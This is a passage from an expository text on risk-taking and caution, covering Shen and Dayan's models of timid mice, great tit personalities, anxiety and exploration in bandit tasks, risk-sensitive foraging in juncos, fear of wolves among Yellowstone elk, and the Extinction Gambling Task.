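This does not establish that timid mice were more averse to risk, because a mouse that exaggerates the importance of danger can behave just like one that overestimates its probability. In the example, judging by the worst fifth of outcomes gives −2, and so does believing that the loss has a 50% chance instead of 10%, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Shen and Dayan found this trade-off throughout the range of settings that fitted each mouse. The same timid mouse could be fitted with a pessimistic hazard prior and little aversion to risk, or with a more optimistic prior and a strong aversion.

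Shen and Dayan also tried each explanation alone. With α fixed at 1, so that no mouse was averse to risk, differences in hazard priors fitted the full range of behaviour equally well. Differences in α, with the same prior for every mouse, did not fit the full range. Some mice, for example, moved from two-turn cautious visits to three-turn confident ones and never stayed for four turns. To reproduce this, the model needs a steep rise in danger at the fourth turn. Lowering α for a mouse that moves from two turns to four only delays the change until, at low enough α, the mouse becomes timid and never changes. Shen and Dayan report both results without showing the data.

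The comparison favours priors, but the hazard prior has six adjustable parameters, a mean and a spread for each of three turns, while CVaR has only one. The complete model has nine, counting the size of the pool and its refill rate, and Shen and Dayan fitted it to only four or five summary measures for each mouse. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a mouse holds the particular beliefs the model assigns to it. The model also cannot account for the few mice that made shorter visits late in the experiment, because its visits can only grow longer.

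Mice that already knew the toy show how hard it is to separate the two kinds of caution. Eight of the nine behaved like brave mice, and, as expected, the model's estimates of danger were lower and more certain for them than for brave mice facing a new toy. But their fitted α was also higher, which implies less aversion to risk. If aversion to risk is a stable trait, a few sessions with the toy should not change it. Shen and Dayan call this result surprising and say they cannot check it with these data, because a higher α and a lower hazard prior have such similar effects. Choices made after a mouse has learned the true danger would be more informative, because aversion to risk should persist while a mistaken prior should fade.

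## Bold and shy animals, anxious people

The mice that spent little time near the new toy on its first day mostly kept away on later days too. Biologists treat a difference between individuals like this as a personality trait if it lasts much longer than a few days and shows up in more than one kind of test. Boldness, a readiness to act where there may be danger, is one of the traits they study most.

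### Repeatability

To find out how lasting a difference is, researchers test the same animals more than once and calculate

repeatability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

Repeatability is 0 if individuals do not differ in any lasting way and 1 if every animal gets the same score each time. *Individual-level personality influences social foraging and collective behaviour in wild birds* reports a repeatability of 0.34 for exploration by wild great tits in Wytham, near Oxford. A bird that scores 10 points above average on one test should therefore score about 3.4 points above average on the next. One test is too unreliable to judge a single bird, but the average of four would have a repeatability of about 0.67. The great tits are typical, since Alison Bell, Shala Hankison and Kate Laskowski found an average of 0.37 in 2009 across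 several hundred published estimates, covering many behaviours and species.

The timing of the tests matters because a bird that is ill or hungry all week will score low twice that week, whatever its temperament. Drent reports in *The impact of continuous variation in heritable personalities on the social structure* that great tits' scores rose and fell with the time of year but the differences between birds persisted. The scores also correlated with boldness, risk-taking, aggressiveness and the tendency to form routines. In *Individuality, exploration and foraging in hand raised juvenile Great Tits*, Drent and Marchetti (1999) combined birds' reactions to a strange room and a strange object into one score. They found that high scorers usually won fights and low scorers seldom started them.

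### Great tits in rich and poor years

Niels Dingemanse and his co-workers in the Netherlands caught wild great tits, kept them overnight and the next morning let each one into an unfamiliar room with five artificial trees. They counted each bird's flights and hops in the first two minutes, then released it where they had caught it. Birds with high counts are called "fast explorers" and birds with low counts "slow explorers".

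When the researchers caught and tested the same birds again, the repeatability of their scores was between 0.27 and 0.48. By comparing parents with offspring and siblings with each other, they estimated that genes accounted for roughly 20% to 40% of the variation in scores. Drent and others also bred great tits for high or low scores over four generations, and from the response they estimated a heritability of about 54%. The higher figure is unsurprising, because these birds were hand-raised and so shared an upbringing, and their scores combined several tests, which reduces noise.

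Birds that explore quickly in the room test do not necessarily gather more information. In *Personality and Information Gathering in Free-Ranging Great Tits*, van Overveld and Matthysen (2013) removed the food from feeding stations and recorded which birds came back. In two summer experiments, fast-exploring juveniles visited the empty feeders less often than slow ones did, while in winter personality made no difference. The room test therefore measures something closer to low neophobia than to directed exploration, which would lead a bird to revisit a feeder when it was unsure whether the food had returned.

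If one temperament were always better, natural selection should have removed the other. Dingemanse, Both and colleagues (2004), in *Fitness consequences of avian personalities in a fluctuating environment*, compared adult birds' scores with their survival from year to year and found that the better temperament depended on the year and the bird's sex. When beech trees produced few nuts, an important winter food, fast females and slow males survived better. In a year with plenty of nuts, slow females and fast males did. The relationship between parents' temperament and the number of their offspring that survived to breed also changed between years.

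The researchers suggested that competition explains the reversal. Males usually dominate females at feeding places, so when food is scarce, females have to fight for it, and aggressive females do better. After a winter with plenty of food, more birds are alive in spring, so males have to fight harder for territories. The explanation is plausible, but the study covered few years, and other things may have changed along with the beech crop.

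Innovations-report's *Competition favors shy tits* describes a later study in which Dingemanse and others followed birds in 600 nest boxes across 12 woodlots for four years. As the population grew denser, fast explorers survived less well and slow explorers better, mostly because of differences in density between years rather than between woodlots. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier explanation, in which crowding helped fast males. Rank may also depend on circumstances. According to *The relation between dominance and exploratory behavior is context-dependent* (2004), fast-exploring juveniles without a territory ranked below slow ones. Both survival studies found that selection on temperament changes over time, but they differ on which conditions favour which birds.

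### Does boldness shorten life?

Theorists have long proposed a simpler reason for the variety. Bold animals might get more food and mates but die younger, so bold and shy animals leave about the same number of descendants. In 2008 Brian Smith and Daniel Blumstein combined published studies of many species and found that bolder animals, especially males, had more offspring but survived less well.

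In 2020 María Moiron, Kate Laskowski and Petri Niemelä re-examined survival and found no general tendency for animals that take more risks to die sooner. In the wild such animals lived longer than cautious ones, and in the laboratory there was no difference. Behaviour explained about 6% of the variation in survival, but the direction of the relationship differed from study to study.

The findings disagree partly because the researchers defined risky behaviour differently. Smith and Blumstein analysed boldness, exploration and aggression separately and found that animals that explored more survived better. Moiron and her co-workers studied risky behaviour in general. Pooling exploration with boldness is therefore likely to show a smaller reduction in survival from risk-taking than analysing boldness alone.

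A more basic problem is that animals in good condition may be able to take more risks. Suppose that 80% of well-fed shy animals and 40% of thin shy ones survive the year, and that being bold lowers each figure by 10 percentage points. If four-fifths of the well-fed animals are bold but only a fifth of the thin ones are, and the two groups are equally large, then 62% of all bold animals survive and only 48% of shy ones. Bold animals survive more often even though boldness lowers every animal's chance of survival. Moiron and her co-workers proposed an explanation of this kind for their result in the wild. To measure the effect of boldness itself, researchers would have to change animals' boldness without changing their condition, which is hard.

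Averaging also hides effects that reverse. Researchers found no link between boldness and breeding success in a long-lived seabird in 2011. *Personality, Foraging and Fitness Consequences in a Long Lived Seabird* reports that over several years bold females did better, particularly when the sea was unusually warm. Combining such results with those for great tits in a meta-analysis might give an average effect near zero, even though temperament matters in nearly every year.

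### Anxiety and the lesser-known machine

Psychologists have two opposite expectations about how anxious people explore. Like a timid mouse, an anxious person may avoid situations she believes are dangerous and so never find out that they are safe. But she may also feel unsure for longer than other people and keep looking for information.

In *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking Are Associated With Greater Anxiety and Depression*, Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022) had 416 people in Tucson, Arizona, most of them students, play 80 games of the Horizon Task. They scored directed exploration as the information bonus at six free choices minus the bonus at one. People with more symptoms of depression, or more anxiety at the time of the test, had lower scores. The link was weak, accounting for about 2% of the variation in symptoms, and the researchers found no link with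 trait anxiety, a person's general tendency to be anxious.

A player can score low on this measure without avoiding the lesser-known machine. Suppose one player has a bonus of 1 point with one choice left and 7 points with six, and another has 5 and 7. The first scores 6 and the second scores 2, although both are equally keen on the lesser-known machine when trying it is useful. The anxious participants were more like the second player. Anxiety correlated with a higher bonus at one choice (0.14) and hardly at all with the bonus at six (−0.04). They were looking for information that could not help them, as were the people who paid to see lottery results early. Smith and colleagues call this "ambiguity aversion", meaning an urge to settle uncertainty, whereas Ellsberg's chooser avoids it. There was also moderate evidence that depression was associated with a lower bonus at six choices, after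 the researchers controlled for the bonus at one.

Fan and colleagues sorted answers to anxiety questionnaires into bodily symptoms such as sweating and trembling, worrying thoughts, a lack of positive feelings, and low self-esteem. In two online experiments, with 501 and 484 people, players chose between machines labelled "stable" or "fluctuating". People with more bodily anxiety gave less weight to how uncertain they should have been about one machine relative to the other. By a rough calculation from the fitted weights, someone one standard deviation above average on bodily anxiety had about half the usual uncertainty bonus in the first experiment and three-quarters of it in the second. Both results were only just significant (p = 0.034 and 0.032), and the researchers did not correct for testing four kinds of anxiety, but the second experiment repeated the first result. Worrying thoughts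 had no reliable effect in either experiment.

In the second experiment, players also predicted what a machine would pay next and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. When one machine was objectively more uncertain than the other, the confidence ratings of people with more bodily anxiety differed less between the two. They may have explored less because they did not notice how little they knew. Fan and colleagues could not test this directly, since they asked for ratings only at the end of each round. They add that avoiding a fluctuating machine is self-reinforcing, because the player becomes less sure of it as her last observation goes out of date.

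### Worry, and a mask that makes breathing harder

Those studies compared people who already differed in anxiety, but Li, Lavalley and colleagues (2024), in *Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders*, deliberately made people anxious. They had 61 patients with anxiety or depressive disorders and 58 healthy people play the Horizon Task twice while wearing a breathing mask. In one run, a valve made it harder to breathe in, which caused moderate anxiety in the patients and mild anxiety in the healthy participants.

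The patients' directed exploration fell from 5.7 points to 4.9 under resistance, while the healthy group's stayed at a lower level in both runs. Li and colleagues conclude that patients explore more than healthy people at rest and that bodily anxiety reduces this. The evidence for the reduction is modest (p = 0.048 for the difference between the groups' responses), and the evidence that patients started higher is weaker. The abstract reports an effect size of 0.39 with p = 0.039 for that starting difference, but the detailed results give that p-value for the patients' fall between the two runs. Five patients and two healthy people left because the mask was too uncomfortable, so the experiment may have lost some of the people it affected most.

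Worry, by contrast, seems to make people explore more. Witte, Wise and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the unexplored*, used a bandit task with many options, in which neighbouring options paid similar amounts and exploring too much carried a risk. People who worried more had a stronger preference for options they had not tried, and did not merely choose more randomly. A second study tried to reduce worry with an exercise based on psychotherapy. The researchers conclude that worrying "may be a causal factor" in increased exploration. Their caution is justified, because the exercise may also have changed people's mood or attention.

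Neuroscience News reports a study of more than 1,000 people by Alexander Herman of the University of Minnesota and others. Anxious participants behaved as if the payoffs changed often, and explored more, especially after bad results. Apathetic participants behaved as if the results were mostly random, and explored less. Piray's proof would lead one to expect this pattern. But the researchers inferred these beliefs from a model of people's choices, without manipulating the beliefs.

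### Reconciling the results

One proposal is that bodily anxiety reduces exploration and worry increases it. This fits the breathing experiment, Fan and colleagues' results for bodily symptoms, and the studies of worry. It does not explain why worrying thoughts made no difference in Fan and colleagues' experiments. A related idea is that lasting anxiety keeps people uncertain and so makes them look for information, while anxiety in the moment makes them stop looking.

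The link between anxiety and exploration also seems to depend on the task. *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* counts three studies that linked anxiety to more exploration and three that linked it to less. The first three all used bandit tasks with several arms, and the others used foraging games, the Horizon Task or bandits with changing payoffs. Price may be another factor, as the slot-machine games do not charge for information. In *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, anxiety was linked to more information-seeking overall, but people with more bodily anxiety wanted information less when it was free.

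The measures may also be too noisy to show a stable relationship. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, gave 236 people three different bandit tasks and tested 175 of them again six weeks later. The repeatability of directed exploration was 0.30 in the Horizon Task and 0.51 in each of the other two, much like the figures for great tits. Agreement between tasks was poorer, with people's scores in the Horizon Task correlating at only 0.12 and 0.17 with their scores in the others. They found no significant link between exploration and anxiety or depression, even after they combined the tasks to reduce noise.

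Low repeatability makes true correlations look smaller. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the Horizon Task one of 0.3, a true correlation of −0.3 will appear as about −0.16, close to what Smith and colleagues found. Noise also makes it easier to mistake a chance result for a discovery, especially when researchers test several kinds of anxiety against several kinds of exploration. The opposing effects of worry and bodily anxiety are therefore still a hypothesis, which a large experiment with several tasks could test.

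### Averages and mixed groups

Players in Smith and colleagues' experiment had an average directed exploration score of 6.3 points, with a standard deviation of 11.8. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 30% of players would have had a negative score, meaning that they favoured the lesser-known machine less when they had more choices ahead. Some of that spread is measurement error. If only 30% of the variance comes from lasting differences between players, as the repeatability Witte and colleagues found would suggest, the share falls to about one player in six, so the claim that people explore more when information is useful would still be false for a sizeable minority.

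A group average can also describe a policy that few or none of the animals follow. Most of the mice with the toy were either brave or timid, so a model fitted to their average would have described a moderately cautious mouse, and only a few mice were like that. A mix of brave and timid mice can also prepare the group for both possibilities, which a single moderately cautious mouse cannot do. If the toy is harmless, the brave mice find that out and use the space around it, and if it is deadly, the timid ones survive. Some plants get similar protection by producing seeds that behave differently from one another.

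In great tits, the mix of fast and slow explorers affects how a whole flock feeds. At feeding sites in Wytham, slow explorers moved towards the crowded part of the flock, while fast explorers tended to feed at its edges. In simulations, flocks with both temperaments moved around more within a feeding site without breaking up. Slow juveniles also keep checking empty feeders, which may help the flock if other birds notice when the juveniles find food there again.

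Changing conditions are a better explanation than these group benefits for why both temperaments persist, because selection acts mainly through each bird's own survival and offspring. Mouchet, in a doctoral thesis on great tits, points out that differences between places can maintain variety in temperament across environments, while differences between years can maintain it within a single environment. She also found that fast explorers' breeding declined late in life, while slow explorers laid clutches of similar size throughout, so the two temperaments may distribute their breeding effort differently over a lifetime.

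Nobody has shown that a mixture of anxious and carefree people benefits a human group in the same way. In the slot-machine experiments, each participant played alone and could not learn from anyone else's losses.

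## Foraging under the threat of starvation and predators

Whether fast or slow great tits survived better depended partly on how much food was available that year. Food can also change which risks a single bird takes from day to day. A small bird in winter cannot feed at night, so it must eat enough before dark to last until morning. In 1980 Thomas Caraco and two co-workers tested how this deadline affects choice in yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. One feeding station always gave the same number of seeds, while the other gave a varying number with the same average. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, the juncos preferred the constant station when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it.

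### Juncos with a deadline

Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, repeated the test with four birds of a related species and calculated how much each had to eat. At 10 °C, with ten hours of light, a junco needs about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight. It ate about 163 in the first hour and a half, which left 602 to find. Caraco then removed the food for one, two or four hours before feeding the bird at 120, 90 or 60 seeds an hour.

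In each test, the bird first made 24 visits with food at only one station at a time, so that it could learn what each station gave. It then made 25 free choices, and Caraco counted a preference if the bird chose the same station at least 18 times.

| Seeds the bird could expect before dark (602 needed) | Tests | Preferred constant | Preferred variable | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
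| 900 | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| 585 | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| 270 | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The birds knew the odds from the learning visits, so they were choosing under risk, not ambiguity. A junco that chose the variable station was gambling and had little left to learn about it. Most birds still made a few visits to the station they liked less. Caraco suspected they were checking it, since food sources change, but could not rule out that they were mixing the two stations to get a level of variation that suited them.

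### The energy-budget rule

The ecologist David Stephens formalised the explanation in 1981. Under his energy-budget rule, an animal should avoid variation when it can expect to meet its needs and seek variation when it cannot.

Suppose one patch gives 18 units of food for certain, and another gives 10 or 26 with equal probability. A bird that needs 20 units by dusk will starve at the first patch but has an even chance of surviving at the second. A bird that needs 16 is safe at the first patch and would starve half the time at the second. Both patches average 18 units, so a bird that considered only averages would have no reason to prefer either.

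A day's foraging usually consists of many small finds, and their total roughly follows a bell curve. Stephens's z-score measures how far the need lies above the expected total, in standard deviations:

z = (food needed − expected total) / standard deviation of the total

The bird should choose the option with the lowest z. Suppose both patches again average 18, with a standard deviation of 2 at the steady patch and 8 at the variable one. For the bird that needs 20, z is 1 at the steady patch and 0.25 at the variable one, so its chances of surviving are 16% and 40%. For the bird that needs 16, z is −1 at the steady patch and −0.25 at the variable one, so its chances are 84% and 60%.

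Starvation is a terminal loss. In the casino example, the chance of a fatal outcome made the unfamiliar machine less attractive, but here the predictable option leads to starvation, so a hungry bird that always avoided variation would die.

The rule needs qualifying at the extremes. A bird that needs 40 units will almost certainly starve whatever it does, and one that needs 2 will almost certainly survive, so neither has much reason to prefer one patch over another. Lim and others reformulated the rule along these lines, according to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*.

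An animal may also have more than one threshold. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, give the case of an animal that needs one level of energy to survive and a higher one to breed as well. Suppose survival takes 16 units and is worth 5, and reaching 22 units is worth 7 in total. A guaranteed 19 units is then worth 5. An even chance of 16 or 22 is worth 6, because the animal always survives and sometimes breeds. An even chance of 10 or 28 is worth only 3.5, because the animal dies half the time. The animal should therefore choose the middle amount of variation, as rufous hummingbirds did in one experiment.

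### How the rule fared

Caraco's early experiments were flawed because the experimenters made the wait after each reward proportional to its size, to hold each bird to its planned intake. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) point out in *Risky Theories* that the variable station therefore varied in delay as well as in amount. Large rewards also could not leave a junco with more seeds by nightfall, because longer waits cancelled them out. The hungriest birds could expect 270 seeds and needed 602, and no run of luck could have closed that gap. Their risk-taking may still reflect a habit that helps in the wild.

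A 1990 experiment by Caraco and others varied the temperature but kept the feeding schedule the same. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between four seeds every time and an even chance of one or seven. They preferred the constant four at 19 °C and the gamble at 1 °C, when keeping warm takes more energy.

Other tests have given the rule less support. Kacelnik and Bateson found 19 experiments in which researchers varied both the amount of food on offer and how well supplied the animals were. Fourteen showed some shift towards gambling when supplies were short, but only eight showed a full reversal from avoiding variation to seeking it. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the rule's true record was worse, because experiments that find no effect are harder to publish. Houston and Rosenström report that when Kacelnik and El Mouden counted again in 2013, only 10 of 35 studies had found the predicted switch.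 These counts depend on what each experimenter expected the animals to do, and experimenters can misjudge the conditions for which a species evolved.

The order of an animal's choices also gives reason to doubt the rule. A bird that is short of food and loses a gamble is even further behind, so under the rule it should gamble again. Monkeys and people often do the opposite, staying with a variable option after a win and leaving it after a loss.

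A rival explanation is based on how animals remember amounts and delays. In scalar utility theory, an animal's memory of a quantity has an error proportional to the quantity's size. To choose, the animal draws one remembered value for each option and takes the better one. Suppose one station always gives four seeds, another gives one or seven with equal probability, and the error has a standard deviation of 40% of the amount, as researchers have estimated for starlings. Larger amounts are remembered less precisely, so the animal remembers the seven as less than the four about 18% of the time, but the one as more than the four only about 3% of the time. Overall, it picks the variable station on about 43% of choices. If the numbers are minutes of waiting, smaller is better, and the same errors lead it to pick the variable station about 57% of the time.

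This fits the pattern in the 1996 review, in which animals mostly avoided variable amounts or were indifferent to them, and nearly always preferred variable delays. But the theory does not include hunger, so it cannot explain why cold juncos gamble and warm ones do not. It also predicts that animals never prefer an even chance of two amounts to their average, but Houston and Rosenström list 15 studies in which pigeons, rats, monkeys, apes, people or jays did. They conclude that no simple general theory, whether based on survival or on memory, explains the evidence.

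Newer work still finds shifts in risk preference that fall short of a reversal. In a 2025 experiment, *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats travelled between patches with steady rewards and patches with variable rewards of the same average. When the journey was short, the rats spent less time in the variable patches. When it was long, which made the whole environment poorer, they spent equal time in both. The energy-budget rule predicts a shift in this direction, but the rats never came to prefer the variable patches.

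Rhesus macaques readily gamble for juice in the laboratory, but they avoided variable rewards when they foraged in a large enclosure. Results from small cages and repeated trials may therefore poorly predict how animals behave when they have to move around to find food.

### When to leave a patch

The simplest energy-budget models treat starvation as the only way to die, but many animals can also be eaten while they feed. If a hawk has a 10% chance of killing a bird at the patch with 18 certain units, the bird that needs 16 survives there 90% of the time, which is still better than the gamble. If the hawk's chance is 60%, the gamble is better, provided that no hawk hunts at the other patch.

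Ecologists measure this trade-off by the food that an animal leaves behind. As it empties a patch, each further mouthful takes longer to find, and at some point it does better to go. The density of food that remains when it leaves is the giving-up density. On an account that the ecologist Joel Brown developed, a forager should leave when

harvest rate = energy spent + cost of danger + value of missed opportunities

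with every term in food per minute. The cost of danger is

chance of being killed per minute × value of staying alive / value of one more unit of food

A hypothetical gerbil searches a tray of sand for seeds. Each minute, it finds half as many seeds as remain in each litre of sand. It burns 2 seeds' worth of energy a minute and gives up 1 more seed a minute that it could gain elsewhere. Under a bush, where nothing threatens it, it should stay until it finds only 3 seeds a minute, which leaves 6 seeds per litre. In the open, it has a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying each minute, and staying alive is worth 300,000 seeds to it. The danger is equivalent to losing 3 seeds a minute, so the gerbil should leave 12 seeds per litre. If it is so hungry that each seed is worth twice as much, the danger is equivalent to losing only 1.5 seeds a minute, and it should leave 9 seeds per litre.

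A researcher can therefore set out identical trays, sieve the sand afterwards and use the seeds left in each tray to infer how dangerous the animal judged feeding there to be. The method relies on the animal finding seeds equally easily in every tray and on other conditions being the same.

### Elk and the return of wolves

Wolves returned to Yellowstone National Park after an absence of about 50 years. *Yellowstone After Wolves* reports that 31 were released in 1995 and 1996. In *Wolves, elk, and bison* (2001), Laundré, Hernández and Altendorf introduced the phrase "landscape of fear" for the effect they expected wolves to have on their prey. They pictured elk as living in a second landscape laid over the physical one, in which hills and valleys represent danger instead of height.

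The packs settled first in the Lamar Valley and took several years to spread, so the researchers could compare the valley with other parts of the park. In late spring each year from 1996 to 2000, they parked by the road, chose a feeding elk and timed how long it spent with its head up, looking around. They watched each animal for up to 30 minutes.

| Share of time spent looking around | Wolf areas, first year | Wolf areas, second year | Areas without wolves at the start, first year | The same areas, fifth year |
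|---|---|---|---|---|
| Females with calves | 26% | 48% | 20% | 43% |
| Females without calves | 19% | 35% | 12% | 31% |

Males spent about 13% of their time looking around, whether or not wolves were present. Females looked around more where there were wolves, which left them less time to feed. By the second year, mothers in areas with wolves spent about 47% of their time looking around.

Wolves were not randomly assigned to valleys, so the valleys may have differed in other ways. Still, females in the initially wolf-free areas became more watchful after wolves moved in, which a fixed difference between valleys cannot explain. The figures are weaker evidence of how much food the elk lost, because an animal that eats more slowly can also feed for longer.

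Bison reacted less to wolves than elk did. Females with calves spent 19% of their time looking around in wolf areas and 9% elsewhere. Females without calves were more watchful in the first year of observation but relaxed over the next two. Hernández and Laundré (2005) followed up by studying where the animals fed and how good their diet was, and found changes in elk but not in bison.

### Did fear regrow the trees?

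The elk study became part of a larger claim that fear of wolves kept Yellowstone's elk away from dangerous places and so let young aspen and willow grow there. *Are wolves saving Yellowstone's aspen trees from elk?* (2010) reports a study in *Ecology* that cast doubt on this. Fear did not seem to stop elk from eating aspen, and the article attributes this to winter hunger. Morell (2013), in *'Landscape of Fear' Not Impacting Yellowstone's Elk*, describes another study that disputed the idea. It concluded that young trees were eaten less because predators and people had killed elk, not because the surviving elk changed their behaviour.

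We can't tell from tree growth alone whether fear of predators changed where elk feed. If wolves and hunters halve a herd, it eats about half as many shoots, even if each remaining elk feeds where it did before. To attribute reduced browsing to fear, researchers have to show that the elk moved.

Michel Kohl and Dan MacNulty of Utah State University analyzed movement records from 27 elk that wore satellite collars between 2001 and 2004. According to *Predators in Yellowstone “landscape of fear” may not be so scary*, they found that wolves hunted mostly at dawn and dusk, and that elk used dangerous places during the lull at night. This can explain how elk could be watchful and still eat the aspens. An elk may fear a valley at six in the evening and feed there at midnight, which a map that marked the valley as simply dangerous would not show.

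Fear of wolves also changes with experience. A post by the Ecological Society of America reports Joel Berger's suggestion that prey learn to fear predators, and a 2009 finding by Scott Creel and David Christianson that elk can grow used to wolves. There is good evidence that female elk are more watchful around wolves. Whether this helped the trees recover remains in dispute, and much of the argument is about the number of elk rather than their fear.

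### Predator calls without predators

Measuring the effect of fear alone requires frightening wild animals while keeping predators from killing their young. *Perceived Predation Risk Reduces the Number of Offspring Songbirds Produce per Year* (Zanette et al., 2011) describes an experiment that did this with song sparrows on small islands off British Columbia. The researchers protected every nest with electric fencing and netting, and filmed it continuously to check that no predator got in. Loudspeakers played sounds every few minutes, day and night, for four days out of every eight through a 130-day breeding season. Twelve females heard predators such as raccoons, hawks, owls and ravens. Another twelve heard similar-sounding harmless animals such as seals, geese and loons, with a goose's honk matched to a raven's caw, for example.

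The females that heard predators raised about 40% fewer young over the year, 3.8 on average compared with 6.0. Modest losses at each stage added up to this difference. The females laid fewer eggs, fewer of those eggs hatched, and more of the nestlings died. The mothers nested in denser and thornier vegetation, left the nest sooner when a person approached, and sat on the eggs for shorter stretches. Parents brought food less often, and their broods were lighter and lost heat faster when the mother was away.

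Twenty-four females in one season is a small sample, but the difference in young raised is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The experiment also measured only the harm done by caution. The researchers removed the danger but left its signs, so the frightened birds could not benefit from being careful. In ordinary conditions, these sparrows lose at least half their young to predators. A mother who could raise 6.0 young and lost half would be left with 3.0. To do as well, a frightened mother who could raise 3.8 would have to cut her losses to about a fifth of her young through caution. This rough estimate leaves out her own survival, which matters because she can breed again.

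Marek Allen, Michael Clinchy and Zanette later followed the effects of fear over more of the sparrows' lives. The Wildlife Society describes the island work as a five-year study, in which cameras identified ravens, crows, owls and raccoons as the main predators. Parents that heard predators produced 53% fewer young that survived to breed than parents that heard harmless sounds. The researchers estimated that the frightened population would shrink by 9% a year, while the other would grow by 6%. After five years at those rates, the frightened population would be a little under half the size of the other. The estimates are imprecise, and the range for the frightened population is from a 20% yearly decline to 4% growth.

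### Fear of familiar places

Neophobia and the landscape of fear can look alike, since in both an animal gives up food to stay away from something, but the animal is reacting to different things. A mouse that stretches towards a new toy has no experience of it and must rely on a hazard prior. An elk that keeps its head up in the Lamar Valley may have grazed there for years. It is reacting to new evidence about wolves, from their scent, their howls or a chase, and it adjusts its caution to the place, the hour and whether it has a calf beside it.

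Need can weaken caution about both new objects and exposed places, as the thirsty mice showed when they went past a motionless monster to reach water, so hunger does not distinguish the two. Repeated harmless visits should, because most animals eventually feed beside a new object, whereas a tray in the open stays exposed. If hawks still hunt there, a gerbil that has come back safely 99 times should go on leaving more seeds in that tray than in the one under the bush.

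## Games in which one loss ends everything

Researchers cannot expose people to starvation or predators, so they design games in which one bad result ends a player's chance to earn money. *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the simplest. A player chooses 100 times between two lotteries. The safe lottery pays 1p half of the time and nothing otherwise. The risky one pays 10p on 47.5% of draws, nothing on 47.5%, and brings "extinction" on the other 5%. The player knows all these figures and how many choices remain.

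In the Keep condition, an extinct player keeps her winnings but can win nothing more. In the Lose condition, she also forfeits her winnings. In both conditions she must sit through the remaining choices, with a mushroom cloud on the screen in place of her piggy bank, so extinction does not save her time.

Existing theories make conflicting predictions about what people will do. In prospect theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities, which should make them avoid a 5% chance of extinction, but their diminishing sensitivity to losses should make them underrate an extreme loss. Maier and colleagues add that people tend to consider one choice at a time and forget what they could still earn. The risky lottery almost always looks better when each choice is considered alone.

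### Saving the gambles for last

A safe choice is worth 0.5p on average, and a risky one is worth 5p if the player survives it. In the Keep condition, a player who goes extinct loses only her future earnings, which are largest at the start of the game and zero at the last choice. She should therefore make all her safe choices first and her risky ones last.

To find how many gambles to make, suppose she plans N of them. She survives all N with probability 0.95^N, so the Nth adds 5 × 0.95^N pence to her expected winnings. It also replaces a safe choice worth 0.5p. Another gamble is worth making as long as

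5 × 0.95^N > 0.5

The player maximises her expected winnings by playing safe for 56 choices and then gambling on the last 44, because the 44th gamble adds 0.52p and a 45th would add just under the 0.5p she gets from a safe choice. This strategy earns about 113p on average, compared with 94p if she gambles from the start and 50p if she never gambles. Only about 10% of players who follow it reach the end without going extinct, but survival is worth very little by the last few choices.

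A longer game only postpones the gambling, because the best strategy for the last 44 choices stays the same. In a game of 1,000 choices, she should play safe for the first 956.

### When extinction also takes past winnings

In both conditions, choosing the risky lottery over the safe one raises the average payout on that choice by 4.25p but adds a 5% chance of losing whatever is at stake. The gamble is therefore worth taking while the stake is below about 85p, because 5% of 85p is 4.25p. In the Keep condition, the stake is the player's expected future earnings, which shrink as the game goes on.

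In the Lose condition, a player's stake also includes the money she has already won. At the start it is about 50p, the value of 100 safe choices, so she should gamble. Each 10p win raises the stake by 9.5p, because the gamble uses up a safe choice worth 0.5p. Four early wins bring the stake to about 88p, and she should then stop gambling. If she wins nothing on her first few gambles, she has no more to lose than when she started, so she should keep gambling.

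The best strategy for the Lose condition thus depends on luck, unlike in the Keep condition. Maier and colleagues worked it out by backward induction, solving the last choice for every possible amount of winnings, then the second-last, and so on to the first. A player who had to fix the number of gambles in advance would do best with eight, for an expected 57p. Adjusting to luck improves on this only slightly, and never gambling earns 50p, so mistakes in the Lose condition cost little as long as they are on the cautious side.

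### What 157 players did

Maier and colleagues recruited 196 people and kept the 157 who passed their attention and comprehension checks. Each played 20 practice rounds and then one game for real money, in one of the two conditions.

| | Keep | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 90 | 67 |
| Estimated share choosing the risky lottery at choice 50 | 47% | 10% |
| Players who survived all 100 choices | 23% | 57% |
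| Expected survivors under the best strategy | 10% | 67% |

People understood the difference between the conditions. Over the game, they gambled more and more in the Keep condition and less and less in the Lose condition, as they should.

Because more players survived in the Keep condition than the best strategy implies, the researchers concluded that people there were averse to risk. But the survival rate reflects only how many gambles people made, not when they made them. If everyone gambled about 29 times, 23% would be expected to survive. Saving those 29 gambles for the end would earn 109p on average, close to the maximum, while spreading them evenly through the game would earn about 92p. Bad timing therefore reduces expected earnings more than excessive caution does, and the players timed their gambles poorly: nearly half were gambling at choice 50, when nobody should have been. An earlier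 conference abstract on the same game, Maier, Kellen and colleagues' *Risky choices with potentially ‘fatal’ outcomes* (2023), describes people as far too risk-seeking in early trials. Both descriptions can be right if people gamble too readily at the start and not readily enough at the end.

In the Lose condition, players' survival rate did not differ reliably from the best strategy's (p = 0.11), and the researchers were struck by how closely people's choices followed a solution that nobody can calculate without a computer. This resemblance is less impressive than it sounds, because a person who gambled until she was ahead and then protected her winnings would look nearly ideal without planning anything. With only 67 players, the true survival rate could also lie anywhere between 44% and 69%. Early in the game, the two lotteries are so close in value that the researchers had to add a little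 randomness to their simulated ideal player to stop it flipping between always and never gambling.

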